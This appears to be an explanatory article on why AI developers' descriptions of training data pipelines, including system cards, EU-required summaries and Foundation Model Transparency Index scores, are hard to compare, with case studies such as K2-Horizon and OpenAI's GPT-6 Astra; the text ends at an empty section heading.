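# Why AI developers describe training data pipelines inconsistently, and why the resulting disclosures are hard to compare

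## What is a training data pipeline, and where do developers describe it?

A training data pipeline is the sequence of steps between obtaining data and training an AI model on it. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, describe their pipelines in public, some at length and some in a sentence. European Union law calls these developers "providers". Copyright holders, customers, regulators and researchers all read the descriptions, and many of them want to compare developers. This is difficult because developers divide the process at different points, use the same words for different things and report on different parts of it. Researchers found in 2024 that the field lacks a common framework for such descriptions.

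Commercial developers keep most of the detail private, so the easiest pipeline to follow comes from a university. *K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, documents how the team made six language models. The team has also released the code and the pre-training data it built.

Developers measure text in tokens, the units a model processes, which are usually words or parts of words. A program called a tokeniser splits text into tokens, and different tokenisers split the same text differently. The smallest K2-Horizon model has a vocabulary of about 64,000 tokens, while the others have about 250,000, so the same text becomes more tokens for the smallest model. To compensate, the team gave it a window of 40,000 tokens in one phase of training, compared with 32,000 for the others.

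### Obtaining the data

Data acquisition means obtaining data by any route. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), a yearly scoring of how much AI companies disclose, distinguishes public datasets, the developer's own web crawls, licensed data, usage data from the developer's products, new data that people produce for training, and synthetic data, which a model generates or substantially rewrites.

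OpenAI used more or less all of these for its GPT-6 Astra model. *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists among the sources Common Crawl (a public archive of web pages) and pages from OpenAI's own crawler, GPTBot. Partner organisations gave access to non-public material. Conversations with ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex may also be included, subject to users' privacy settings. Experienced professionals created examples of knowledge work, and the earlier models GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 generated synthetic data.

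Nearly all of this data depends on human work, but the people who wrote the web pages were not working for OpenAI. Data labour means only human work done to create, label, rank or check data for building a model. It includes the professionals' examples but not a blog post that GPTBot collected.

Synthetic data can make up a large share of a training corpus. Four of the K2-Horizon models share a pre-training corpus of 22 trillion tokens, of which the K2 Team says about 10 trillion are synthetic. For mathematics, the team started with about 250 million problems, more than 80% of them generated by simple programs. Two models from other developers, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, wrote solutions with their reasoning, producing about 1.2 trillion tokens. GPT-OSS then rewrote Qwen3's solutions as study guides and dialogues, which added roughly 2.1 trillion more. The team did not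 check the solutions against reference answers. It argues that a long solution with a wrong result still contains thousands of tokens of sound steps, which strict checking would discard.

### Processing it

Data processing covers whatever the developer does to acquired data before training: filtering, removing duplicates, rewriting, labelling, and weighting some kinds of data above others. (Rewriting a web page with a model is therefore processing, and it also produces synthetic data. Developers can reasonably report it under either heading.)

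The main steps in the K2 Team's processing of web text are fairly typical. Software identifies the language of each page, drops unwanted web addresses, cleans up individual lines, and removes low-quality documents and personal information. It then removes duplicates in a fixed order of priority, so that if a text appears both in Wikipedia and in a general crawl, it keeps the Wikipedia copy. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey that gives a textbook account of the same steps, explains that duplicates are removed because models tend to memorise text that is repeated too often in their training data.

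The team then graded documents for quality by running three classifiers, which are small trained models, over 7.75 billion documents containing 6.75 trillion tokens. Each classifier's score placed a document in one of 20 ranked buckets, and the best of the three placements determined its quality tier, so a document could reach the top tier on one classifier's score alone. About one token in seven ended up in that tier. A few team members also read random samples of documents, which the team counts among the most valuable parts of the work because it exposed faults in the pipeline.

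The last decision before training is the mix, meaning how much web text, code, mathematics and other data to include. The team again used other models to help choose it. For each of three candidate mixes, it trained 33 small models and extrapolated from their results to the size it meant to build. The mix that scored best in a test at 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) was predicted to be the worst of the three at about 31 billion, and the team followed the prediction.

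### Training in phases

Pre-training is the broad first phase, in which the model learns to predict the next token in web text, code, scientific papers and other data. The largest K2-Horizon model was pre-trained on 15.1 trillion tokens. Mid-training continued next-token prediction on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully selected data, with longer documents, more reasoning and records of AI agents carrying out tasks.

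Post-training shapes how a model behaves. The K2 Team used reinforcement learning to train five specialist versions of its largest model. In this method, the model attempts a task, a verifier scores the outcome, and the training software adjusts the model towards whatever succeeded. The team then merged the five versions into one model and, as a last step, trained it to imitate demonstrations.

Post-training at commercial developers also involves a good deal of human work. At Anthropic, the maker of Claude, human reviewers judge several responses to the same prompt for quality, helpfulness, safety and accuracy, and the company trains on prepared examples of good answers. Reinforcement learning needs tasks, each with a prompt and a grader. The grader may be test code or another language model marking against a rubric. Barber and Denain, who collected answers from 18 people in the industry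 for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, found that specialist start-ups, older data-labelling vendors and developers' own staff all build these tasks. Several of the 18 put the usual price at $200 to $2,000 per task.

Developers decide where one phase stops and the next begins. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (Liu, Neubig and Xiong, 2025) states that mid-training has no standard definition, and uses the term as a working label for any phase between pre-training and post-training, usually with more specialised data than pre-training and more data than post-training. Real pipelines fit this definition loosely.

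- In *Olmo 3* (2025), mid-training is a separate stage of 100 billion tokens, sampled from its own pool.
- In the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), mid-training is about the same size, but it belongs to "base-model training" together with pre-training and a later stage that accustoms the model to long documents.
- The K2 Team does its lengthening inside mid-training, and does not explicitly separate mid-training data from post-training data. Its closing round of demonstrations ran to 330 billion tokens, more than three times the entire mid-training stage of Olmo 3.

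The K2-Horizon team split one batch of synthetic programming solutions by length, putting the shorter ones into pre-training and reserving the longer ones for mid-training.

The plain-language accounts vary too. Anthropic describes training as broadly two steps, pre-training and post-training, but further down gives a longer list, from gathering and filtering material to safety testing and research. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* lists preparing data, pre-training and post-training, with evaluation and improvement continuing after release.

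### Why the pipeline has no obvious edge

In practice, the pipeline is a network with loops rather than a straight sequence of stages. GPT-5.6 wrote some of the data for GPT-6 Astra, and model-based classifiers may have helped to screen that data for illegal material. Barber and Denain report that developers use a model's successful attempts at reinforcement learning tasks as examples in mid-training, so the output of a later phase becomes input to an earlier one.

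Products also supply training data. Anthropic may train on conversations that users submit as feedback, that users have agreed to share, or that the company has flagged for breaking its usage policy. These conversations include Claude's responses, so they are usage data that is partly model-generated. Anthropic may also use the same material at more than one stage, and again for later models.

Public datasets can already contain model-generated text. The K2 Team took about 5.6 trillion tokens of web data from Nemotron, a family of datasets published by the chip company NVIDIA. Around three quarters of those tokens are synthetic rephrasings, translations, and questions and answers that NVIDIA generated from web pages. The team also built a search engine over its own web corpus and part of the Nemotron data, retrieved eight documents for each of about six million questions, and had GPT-OSS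 write new texts from those documents. This produced another 3.2 trillion tokens. A single web page could therefore enter the training data in its original form, as NVIDIA's paraphrase, and through texts that GPT-OSS wrote from it.

Narrowly defined, K2-Horizon's training data is the text that the models processed in training. A wider definition adds the documents from which other models generated that text. A still wider one adds whatever Qwen3 and GPT-OSS were trained on, which the K2 Team has no way of listing. I see no technical reason to choose one definition over the others.

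### The documents

Developers describe their pipelines in several kinds of document, each written for different readers. The oldest formats, the datasheet and the model card, come from academic proposals. A dataset's creators write a datasheet for people deciding whether to use the dataset, answering a set list of questions about its origin, contents and uses. One sample question in *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025) is who funded the dataset. *Eval Factsheets* (2025) traces the format to a paper by Gebru and colleagues. A model's developer writes a model card for prospective users, under suggested headings such as intended use and performance. *EvalCards* (2025) points out that a datasheet covers only one dataset, while a current model may draw on dozens. Nobody enforces either template, and earlier studies found the completed documents often inconsistent or incomplete.

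Large commercial developers now publish a system card with a new model. They write it for the public and for safety researchers, mainly to report on risks and safeguards, and they decide which questions it answers. A card may cover training data only briefly. The data and training section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has one sentence about the datasets, which says that they were diverse and that OpenAI filtered them, partly to reduce personal information. Two months earlier, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) had at least named the broad sources: the public internet, partners, users, human trainers and researchers.

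Technical reports, such as the one on K2-Horizon, are written by the researchers who built the model, for other researchers. They don't follow a fixed set of questions either, and they tend to focus on what was new or difficult.

Transparency reports do have fixed questions. In *Foundation Model Transparency Reports*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) proposed that developers regularly publish these reports for governments, customers and the public, as social media companies do for takedown requests. The questions would be the indicators of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on each one. The 2025 index has 100 indicators, 20 of them on data. Developers do not always write the reports themselves. Wan and colleagues gathered the information for six companies, and in Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, the answer on how the company acquires data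 is a passage from the Claude 4 system card.

Legally required summaries are the newest kind. Developers write them for the public and for people whose rights the training may affect. The European Union prescribes a form with set questions. OpenAI's answers for GPT-6 Astra fill seven pages and are dated one day before the system card with its single sentence. California requires a summary but supplies no form, and OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers the company's systems in general. The last kind is privacy notices and help pages, such as Anthropic's and OpenAI's accounts of the training stages. Companies write these for users and for people whose personal data may be in the training material, again with no common list of questions.

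### What it takes to compare two disclosures

Two disclosures are comparable when they answer the same question, cover the same scope, and use the same method of measurement. Even true statements can fail any of these conditions. Two imaginary developers, Alder and Birch, serve as an example here, with synthetic data as the subject.

- **Question.** Alder states that 10% of its data is synthetic. Birch states that it uses synthetic data to teach its model rare languages. One has answered "how much?" and the other "what for?"
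- **Scope.** Alder reports 10% for pre-training. Birch reports 15% for all phases together. The whole gap could lie in the later phases, which Alder left out.
- **Measurement.** Alder and Birch have identical data, in which one document in ten is synthetic and the synthetic documents are five times as long as the others. Alder counts documents and reports 10%. Birch counts tokens and reports 36%.

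Bommasani and colleagues describe the measurement problem in social media reports, where platforms could count "users" in different ways and often did not explain their method.

Inconsistent disclosure is a different problem from secrecy. If Birch had published nothing about synthetic data, that would have been secrecy, and the remedy would be to publish. In the examples above, both companies published, but their categories or measures do not match. In less clear cases, a developer gives a figure without making its scope clear, so readers cannot tell whether a comparison would be sound. This can happen even with very open developers. The K2 Team describes its figure of 10 trillion synthetic tokens once as the output of its own pipelines and once as the synthetic part of what the models trained on. These quantities differ because the models also trained on synthetic text from the Nemotron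 datasets.

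## What have researchers found when they compared developers' disclosures?

The 2024 finding that the field lacks a common framework comes from Bommasani and colleagues, who proposed that developers publish regular transparency reports. To show what such a report could contain, they filled one in with information that developers had already made public. They were commenting on this sample report when they noted the missing framework, so the finding depends heavily on how they compiled the report.

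### One report from nine developers

The researchers started from the first Foundation Model Transparency Index, for which largely the same group had scored ten developers in October 2023. The index had 100 indicators, and a developer earned one point for each indicator on which it had disclosed enough. Most of the ten gave no information on more than half of the indicators, so no single developer could have supplied a useful example, and the researchers made a composite instead. For each indicator, they picked the disclosure that best exemplified transparency from the developers that had earned the point, with some preference for showing a variety of developers.

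At least one developer had earned the point on 82 of the 100 indicators. The finished sample uses answers from nine of the ten developers and leaves out only Amazon, which had scored lowest. These are its main entries on data and labour:

| Indicator | Model named | Answer in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Data size | BLOOMZ | 363 billion tokens |
| Data sources | BLOOMZ | Two datasets, ROOTS and xP3 |
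| Source selection, curation and augmentation | BLOOMZ | References to research papers |
| Harmful data filtration | BLOOMZ | Filters for the image set LAION-5B |
| Use of human labour | Llama 2 | Reference to the technical report, for fine-tuning, red-teaming and safety evaluation |
| Wages | Claude 2 | Pay per task with bonuses for some workers, pay well above California's minimum wage for others |
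| Instructions for creating data | Claude 2 | Reference to three pages of a research paper |
| Labour protections | GPT-4 | Right to refuse unpleasant tasks, a market wage, breaks, wellness surveys |

BLOOMZ is an open language model from BigScience, a research collaboration organised by the company Hugging Face. BigScience pre-trained the underlying model, BLOOM, on the ROOTS text collection, then used the tasks in xP3 to teach it to follow instructions. The data entries for BLOOMZ are the fullest in the sample, but a reader still cannot tell whether the 363 billion tokens cover ROOTS, xP3 or both.

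The entry on harmful data for BLOOMZ almost certainly describes a different model. LAION-5B is a collection of captioned images, and the filters in the entry rely on CLIP, which matches images to text, and on a detector for unsafe images. BLOOMZ is a text model, and two neighbouring rows list its sources as ROOTS and xP3. The description fits Stable Diffusion 2, an image generator from Stability AI that is the source of several other answers in the sample. A reader who relied on this row would wrongly conclude that BigScience filtered images to train BLOOMZ.

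The sample for labour includes more developers, but their disclosures overlap little. Meta's entry for Llama 2 covers red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and safety evaluation as well as fine-tuning, and it does not separate the work of testing a model from the work of making data to train it. For Claude 2, the instructions to workers come from *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant*, a paper about earlier models. Anthropic published it in April 2022, more than a year before it released Claude 2. Anthropic may have given the same instructions to the people who worked on Claude 2, but the entry does not establish this.

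Pay is the only subject that two developers both covered. Anthropic recruited workers through Mechanical Turk and Upwork, two online marketplaces for freelance work, and stated that it paid the Upwork group "significantly above the minimum wage in California". OpenAI's statement on labour protections for GPT-4 mentions "a market wage commensurate with the work they deliver". Neither company gave a rate, and OpenAI did not identify the market it meant, so a reader cannot work out which company paid more.

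Some facts about data processing appear under headings unrelated to data, so someone who read only the data entries would miss them. Meta left out websites with a lot of personal information when it collected text for Llama 2, and the sample lists this as a privacy mitigation. OpenAI removed some erotic material from GPT-4's pre-training data, and the sample lists this under an indicator about whether a developer's rules for users fit its rules for model behaviour.

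Differences in units also make disclosures hard to compare. The sample lists the development time of Llama 2 as 3.3 million hours, which is about 376 years. Meta must have added up the running time of many processors, but another developer could just as truthfully have reported calendar time, such as "six months".

### How far the sample supports the conclusion

Bommasani and colleagues concluded that developers think about model development and describe their data pipelines in different ways. They warned that developers may answer questions about human labour and data processing inconsistently, which could rule out a direct comparison. They also could not tell, on many of the indicators, whether an answer was partial or complete.

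I think the conclusion is right, but the sample is weak evidence for it. We can only compare two developers if we have their answers to the same question, and the sample has one developer per indicator. All the answers on the size, sources and handling of data are for BLOOMZ, so they cannot show variation between developers. The preference for variety also makes the sample a worse measure of how much developers differ, because deliberately picking different developers makes the result look more mixed than a random selection would.

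The researchers knew more than the sample shows, because members of the team had scored ten developers on 100 indicators a few months earlier and presumably had that reading in mind. But they published no count of how many developers divided the pipeline in each way, so their conclusion is an informed judgement illustrated with examples.

The evidence is stronger when several developers address the same point, as Olmo 3, Instella-MoE and K2-Horizon do with the boundaries of mid-training. A proper measurement would collect every developer's answer to a chosen question and sort the answers by the categories and units they use. The Transparency Index collects developers' answers but scores them instead of sorting them this way.

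### How the index works

Each indicator in the index has a name, a short definition, notes on what would satisfy it and, since 2025, an example of a good answer. The 2025 edition has 34 indicators on the resources that go into a model, 30 on the model itself and 36 on its use after release. The team gathers information about each company, scores it, and sends the company its scores and the reasons for them.

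The index has had three editions so far:

| Edition | Companies scored | Who compiled the information | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | The index team | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | The companies | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Seven companies, and the index team for the other six | 40.69 | 95 |

For the 2025 edition of the index, Wan and colleagues scored 1,300 items, one for each combination of company and indicator. Two team members scored each item independently. They agreed on 89.4% of the items, up from about 85% in the earlier editions, and settled the remaining 138 by discussion. Two people awarding points at random, at the index's average rate, would agree on a little over half of the items, so 89.4% is solid agreement but weaker than it looks. The scorers work from the disclosures and do not audit the data behind them.

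The companies' replies raised their scores considerably. Companies had a week for a first response, and many followed up with long email exchanges and meetings. On average, a company clarified, corrected or updated its disclosures for 18.9 indicators and gained 9.71 points, about a quarter of the final average score. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, gained 19 points.

Data was among the weakest areas. Companies averaged 31% on the 12 indicators about data acquisition. They averaged 15% on the five indicators about the properties of the data, such as its size and the languages in it, which was the lowest average of any area. Eight of the 13 companies scored zero on those five indicators.

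IBM scored 100% in both areas. Without IBM, the averages would be 25% and 8%. A commercial developer can therefore answer every one of these questions, at least for a model like Granite 3.3. Wan and colleagues observed that almost all of IBM's answers copied the format of the team's examples. The Stanford centre that houses the index has partnerships with IBM and Google, and the team states that these ties did not affect the scores.

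A company can do well in one area and poorly in the other. AI21 Labs satisfied 11 of the 12 indicators on data acquisition but none of the five on data properties. It disclosed a lot about where its data came from, but not enough about the data's size or contents to satisfy any indicator. That may be a good disclosure for a copyright holder, but it is a poor one for a researcher who wants to know how much of the training text was in Swahili.

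### What a point tells the reader

The index does help journalists and legislators compare how forthcoming companies are. If IBM has a point for its synthetic data sources and OpenAI does not, the same team applied the same standard to both and found that only IBM had disclosed enough.

Two companies can both earn a point with answers that are hard to compare, so the point doesn't show whether their pipelines are similar. IBM and Writer, which sells AI systems to businesses, were the only companies to disclose what their models cost to build. IBM divided its $10 million total for Granite 3 8B into $4 million for data processing, $2 million for searching for good training settings, $2 million for the final pre-training run and $2 million for post-training. Writer gave a total of $7 million to $8 million, with $6 million for compute and about $1.5 million for research and development.

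Wan and colleagues interpreted the two answers as showing very different spending patterns, with 40% going to data at IBM and 0% at Writer. I doubt this comparison works, because Writer must have processed its data somehow, and its answer has no line for that work. The cost could be included in compute or in research and development, or it could be missing from the total. Both companies earned the point and, as far as anyone can tell, answered honestly, but they categorized their costs differently, which probably explains Writer's 0%.

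The scoring rules allow other mismatches:

- **Missing information.** A company can earn a point by explaining that it lacks the information and naming whoever holds it. It can usually also earn one by explaining that a contract forbids disclosure. So a point for the price of licensed data could stand for a figure at one company and a confidentiality clause at another.
- **Rankings.** Many data indicators ask for the five largest sources by volume. The team was deliberately lenient about how companies ranked them, since it mainly wanted to learn about the most important ones. Two companies with identical data could therefore list their sources in a different order.

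A zero is ambiguous too, because the company may have refused to answer, never mentioned the subject, or answered too vaguely to count. The written answers help because companies now often state that they are withholding information. Amazon acknowledged this for 33 indicators and Google for 30. Anthropic's answers describe the information as proprietary for 27. All 13 sets of answers are available through Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), and they are a better starting point than the scores for comparing pipelines.

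The scores are especially misleading as a measure of similarity. Wan and colleagues calculated how often each pair of companies received the same mark. Midjourney and xAI matched on 88 of the 100 indicators, as did Alibaba and DeepSeek, and no pair matched on more. Midjourney makes an image generator and xAI makes the chatbot Grok, so their training data probably has little in common. They match because both disclosed very little. Each scored 14, and any two companies with that score must agree on at least 72 indicators, whatever they do with their data.

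The 2025 edition offers some evidence that shared questions help. Wan and colleagues report that the companies' answers were more standardised than in earlier years, and they credit the example answers they supplied for the first time. They had also asked companies to write self-contained answers instead of pointing to other documents, which several of the BLOOMZ entries had done in 2024. So developers can use a common format when given one, but the cost figures from IBM and Writer show that they may still use different categories within it.

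The team found that developers characterise capabilities, risks and safeguards in different ways, so it added indicators that ask each company for its own classification. For data acquisition, however, the team supplied the list of routes itself. This makes those answers easier to compare, provided that companies sort their data into the list in the same way.

### Comparing companies that reported in different ways

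In 2025, AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, OpenAI and Writer wrote their own reports. The index team searched public documents and wrote the reports for Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI.

A company that writes its own report can publish facts in it for the first time, whereas the team's searches could only find what was already public. The index therefore measures what the seven companies were willing to disclose when asked, but for the other six it mostly measures what they had disclosed without being asked, although Anthropic and DeepSeek gave feedback on their initial scores.

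The seven companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points, and the other six averaged 25. On data acquisition, the averages were about 49% and 10%. On 59% of the indicators about the resources used to build a model, only companies that wrote their own reports earned any points.

The team probably didn't miss much, at least on data. It also ran an AI agent, built on Claude 4, that searched independently for information about the same six companies. The agent found plenty of extra material about how companies handle the use of their models. On the resources used to build a model, it found at most one additional item per company and missed up to eight that the team had found.

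It is harder to know whether the six are simply more secretive companies. Wan and colleagues tested this with six indicators that a company can satisfy only by publishing something anyone can find, such as its terms of use or its model's weights (the file of numbers that makes up the trained model). The way a company reports should not affect its score on these indicators. Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 4.6 points out of six and the others 3.5, a much smaller gap than in the overall scores. Six indicators make only a rough test, but the result suggests that the two groups do differ in openness and that the way of reporting widens the gap in their scores.

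Anthropic scored 46 and OpenAI scored 35, even though OpenAI wrote its own report and Anthropic did not. Anthropic's lead is fairly reliable, since the difference in method should have favoured OpenAI. Writer's lead over Anthropic is less reliable. Writer scored 72, and some of the 26-point gap may reflect facts that Anthropic would have supplied if it had filled in the form.

The index also leaves out many developers. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the share of companies that agreed to submit reports fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. Ten of the 23 companies the team contacted in 2025, including Apple, Microsoft and NVIDIA, do not appear in the results. One company that declined said it did not see itself as an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy. The index excludes universities and non-profit organisations by design, so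 it omits K2-Horizon and Olmo 3, which have some of the most detailed pipeline descriptions available.

### Comparing one year with another

The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.69 in 2025, but the two numbers come from different tests, so the drop doesn't by itself show that companies became much more secretive. Of the 100 indicators in 2025, 55 were new and nine were unchanged. The team produced the other 36 by rewriting, splitting or merging old ones.

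Some of the rewritten indicators are stricter. In 2024, a company could earn a point by clearly describing several things its model could do, even if the description was incomplete. In 2025, it had to list the capabilities it had specifically trained for in post-training, so a company that repeated its 2024 answer could lose the point.

The set of companies also changed. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI entered the index in 2025 with an average score of 21.5, which pulled the overall average down. The nine companies in both editions averaged about 55 in 2024 and 49 in 2025, a fall of about six points. The rest of the 17-point drop in the overall average came from changes in which companies were included.

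Even the six-point difference has several causes. Seven of the nine companies lost points, while IBM gained 31 and Writer gained 16. Mistral, the French developer, fell the most, from 55 to 18. It wrote its own report in 2024 but not in 2025, and it also switched from a flagship model with public weights to one without. The score doesn't show how much of Mistral's fall came from the new indicators, the missing report, or the change in its business.

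Wan and colleagues were aware of these difficulties, and their reply is that some companies did stop disclosing things they had disclosed before. To show this, they compared individual answers across the years:

- AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data as 1.2 trillion tokens in 2024 and gave no figure in 2025. It also stopped disclosing the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of training.
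- OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as the provider of its computing power in 2024 and named no provider in 2025.
- Meta had published a technical report for Llama 2 but did not publish one for Llama 4. It no longer earned points for its instructions to data workers or for describing the stages of training.

This is the best evidence in the index for a real decline, because a stricter standard cannot explain why a number has disappeared. However, the companies were reporting on newer models, so they did not retract what they had published about the old ones. AI21 Labs's figure of 1.2 trillion tokens still describes an earlier system, but nobody outside the company has the equivalent figure for its successor. Wan and colleagues also give examples rather than a total for the nine unchanged indicators, so the overall size of the decline remains uncertain.

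About half of the companies disclosed their training stages and what each one was meant to achieve. That was fewer than in earlier editions, and Anthropic and OpenAI were among those that disclosed less about them than before. This loss makes pipelines particularly hard to compare, because without the stages a reader often cannot tell which part of the pipeline a data figure refers to.

As of early December 2026, Stanford has not released a 2026 edition. The 2025 paper appeared in a journal in 2026, but it reports the same scores. The latest results cover companies' flagship models from May 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4. They do not cover GPT-6 Astra or the summary that OpenAI published for it under European law. Wan and colleagues aligned their data indicators with the European form and expected the law to raise scores from 2026 onwards, but testing that prediction requires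 a new edition.

In a more recent and narrower comparison, Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, examined 16 prominent models with downloadable weights in August 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that none came with the account of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI requires. Like the index, this comparison tests whether developers disclosed enough, so it doesn't show whether the 16 models' pipelines were similar.

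## How do developers differ in describing where their data comes from?

The 2025 Transparency Index sorts training data by how the developer acquired it. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gives the full wording of the six named acquisition routes, plus a seventh for anything else. In their own documents, developers rarely sort their sources by route alone. They also sort by legal permission and by content, often within a single sentence.

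### Route, permission and content

Developers can describe a data source by how they obtained it, what permission they had to use it, or what it contains. A developer that trains a model on an Italian cookery book, for example, could report that it bought and scanned a printed copy, that the publisher agreed to the use, or that it used recipes in Italian. All three can be true at once, and a reader who knows only one can't work out the others. Publishers mostly care about permission, website owners about how the data was obtained, and researchers who study languages about the content.

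The Chinese developer DeepSeek described the training data of its base model V3 as "plain web pages and e-books", which mainly describes the data's content. According to Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, the index team couldn't tell whether DeepSeek had crawled the e-books or taken them from an existing dataset. This was one reason the team didn't give the answer a point.

Developers often describe their data as "publicly available", which means that anyone can view it. The term doesn't specify whether the developer crawled the material or downloaded it as a dataset, or whether the owner agreed. In Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report*, Meta gives the sources of its Llama 4 models as "publicly available, licensed data and information from Meta's products and services". The index team took "publicly available" to cover both public datasets and crawling. It counted public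 Instagram and Facebook posts as usage data, although they are also publicly available. In its European summary for a later model, Muse Spark, Meta (2026) listed the same sources, including licensed data, under the heading for publicly available datasets.

"Licensed" describes permission, but the index uses it to mean a deal with an outside party. Much public material also carries a licence, including Wikipedia and most open-source code, so a developer that downloads Wikipedia has obtained text that is both licensed and publicly available. Some developers avoid the word. Anthropic listed "non-public data from third parties" for Claude 4, and the index team read this as licensing, which is a reasonable guess, but the two are not always the same. OpenAI's European summary for GPT-6 Astra reports private datasets from third parties that fall outside the form's category of commercially licensed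 data. OpenAI also states that it does not pursue partnerships "solely for access to publicly available data", which leaves room for deals that include some public material.

Developers use "proprietary" in at least three senses in these documents. Anthropic trained Claude 4 on a "proprietary mix" that includes public web pages, so the word describes Anthropic's combination of sources. DeepSeek obtains "proprietary datasets" from other companies under signed agreements, so the word describes data that someone else controls. Alibaba generates synthetic data with its "proprietary professional models", meaning its own models.

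"Web data" and its variants, such as Google's "web-documents", describe where a text appeared but not how the developer obtained it. The developer could have crawled the page itself, taken it from Common Crawl, made a deal with the site, or owned the site already.

### Five developers against the index's list

The table below matches developers' own words to the index's six categories. The Claude 4 wording comes from its system card, as quoted in Stanford CRFM's report on Anthropic. The Gemini 3 Pro wording comes from Google's model card, as reproduced in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) by the think tank Open Future. The Alibaba wording comes from Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen/Wan*, a disclosure statement for the Qwen language models and Wan image and video models, last updated in January 2026.

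| Index category | Anthropic, Claude 4 | OpenAI, o3 | Google, Gemini 3 Pro | Meta, Llama 4 | Alibaba, Qwen and Wan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | "publicly available information" | "publicly available on the internet" | "readily downloadable" datasets | "publicly available" | "publicly available on the internet" |
| Crawling | Same phrase, plus an account of its crawler | Same phrase | "data obtained by crawlers" | Same phrase | Same phrase |
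| Usage data | Data from users who opted in | Information from "our users" | "user data" | Data from "products and services" | No mention |
| Licensed data | "non-public data from third parties" | Information "we partner with third parties to access" | "licensed data" | "licensed" | "non-public data" from partners |
| New human-generated data | Labelling services and paid contractors | "human trainers and researchers" | Data "directly from its workforce" | No mention | Labelling services and paid contractors |
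| Synthetic data | "data we generated internally" | No clear match | "AI-generated synthetic data" | No mention | "synthetic data" |

Google's wording for Gemini 3 Pro fits the categories best. It has a phrase for each one, and the only awkward phrase covers a mix of datasets that Google acquires or generates in the course of business or gets from its workforce. The wording has improved since the previous generation, Gemini 2.5, when Google told the index team that it used "most of these industry methods" and then gave examples sorted by content: web documents, code, images, audio and video. Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* records no point for that answer, partly because "for example" left the team unsure whether the list was complete. Google may well have licensed data for Gemini 2.5, since "most" methods could include licensing, but someone comparing the two descriptions might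 think it started with Gemini 3 Pro.

OpenAI's wording is hard to classify because one clause covers users, paid trainers and researchers together, and says that all of them "provide or generate" information. A researcher might generate information by writing it or by running a model. The index team gave this answer no point either. OpenAI used the same description of sources for GPT-5, and its December 2025 *Update to GPT-5 System Card* repeats it for GPT-5.2. The repetition makes the cards easy to compare, but the wording is so broad that it could still be accurate if OpenAI had changed its data considerably.

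Meta's answer earned the point although it covers only four of the six categories. Meta disclosed nothing in response to the index's separate questions about human-generated and synthetic data. It never ruled out using either, though a reader might assume it used neither. Unlike all five descriptions in the table, the index's sample answer avoids this problem by listing the methods that the imaginary company does not use.

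### The same company, described twice

Anthropic's Claude 4 description also received the point because the scorers interpreted "data we generated internally" as synthetic data. Elsewhere in the same report, however, Anthropic mentions its "internal data generation teams" in its answer on human-generated data, so "data we generated internally" could include examples that employees wrote.

More than a year later, the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 listed different categories: public web content, datasets that Anthropic calls "public and private", and synthetic data from "other models". The new list is clearer about synthetic data but no longer includes users and contractors. Anthropic still uses people's work, since the same card has a separate section on crowd workers who choose between model responses, and the company's privacy notice still includes conversations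 from users who have opted in.

In that notice, Anthropic uses one category, "Third Party Datasets", for data it buys, data others have made openly available, and data it obtains through agreements. The index separates open datasets from licensed ones, so a reader can't convert one list into the other without more information.

Stanford CRFM's *Alibaba Transparency Report* quotes the Qwen3 technical report, which lists its pre-training data as coding, science and mathematics, reasoning tasks, books, multilingual texts and synthetic data. The first five categories describe what the data contains, but "synthetic" describes how it was produced. The categories also overlap, since a mathematics textbook written in Spanish by a model would fit almost all of them. The index team gave this answer no point because they couldn't determine how Alibaba had acquired the data.

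Alibaba Cloud's later statement groups data sources by how the data was obtained, and its phrase "data provided by data-labeling services and paid contractors" matches the Claude 4 card word for word. Despite the shared wording, gaps in Alibaba's statement make the two companies harder to compare. The statement doesn't mention usage data, although the privacy policy for Qwen Chat allows Alibaba to use de-identified user content to improve its models. It also lists public internet content and third-party datasets as the sources for pre-training and mentions synthetic data only for post-training. According to the technical report, however, Alibaba used its own models to generate trillions of tokens for Qwen3's pre-training. The statement covers a wider range of models, so Alibaba may have changed its methods for some of them, or it may have left out the synthetic pre-training data.

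Developers also define usage data differently. Anthropic counts conversations with Claude, while Meta counts social media posts as well as conversations with its assistant. Google counts data from users of its products in general. Mistral specifies both users' inputs and its models' replies. DeepSeek states that its research team produces the question-and-answer pairs for later training, "with a small portion potentially based on user input". Someone looking for usage data could easily miss this because it appears in a description of the staff's own work.

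The K2 Team, which released the pre-training data it built for K2-Horizon, largely avoids these problems by naming its sources. A reader can look up each dataset, and each model that generated synthetic data, and sort the material by how it was obtained, what permission covers it or what it contains. Commercial developers could name more of their datasets and models without releasing any data.

### One web page, four headings

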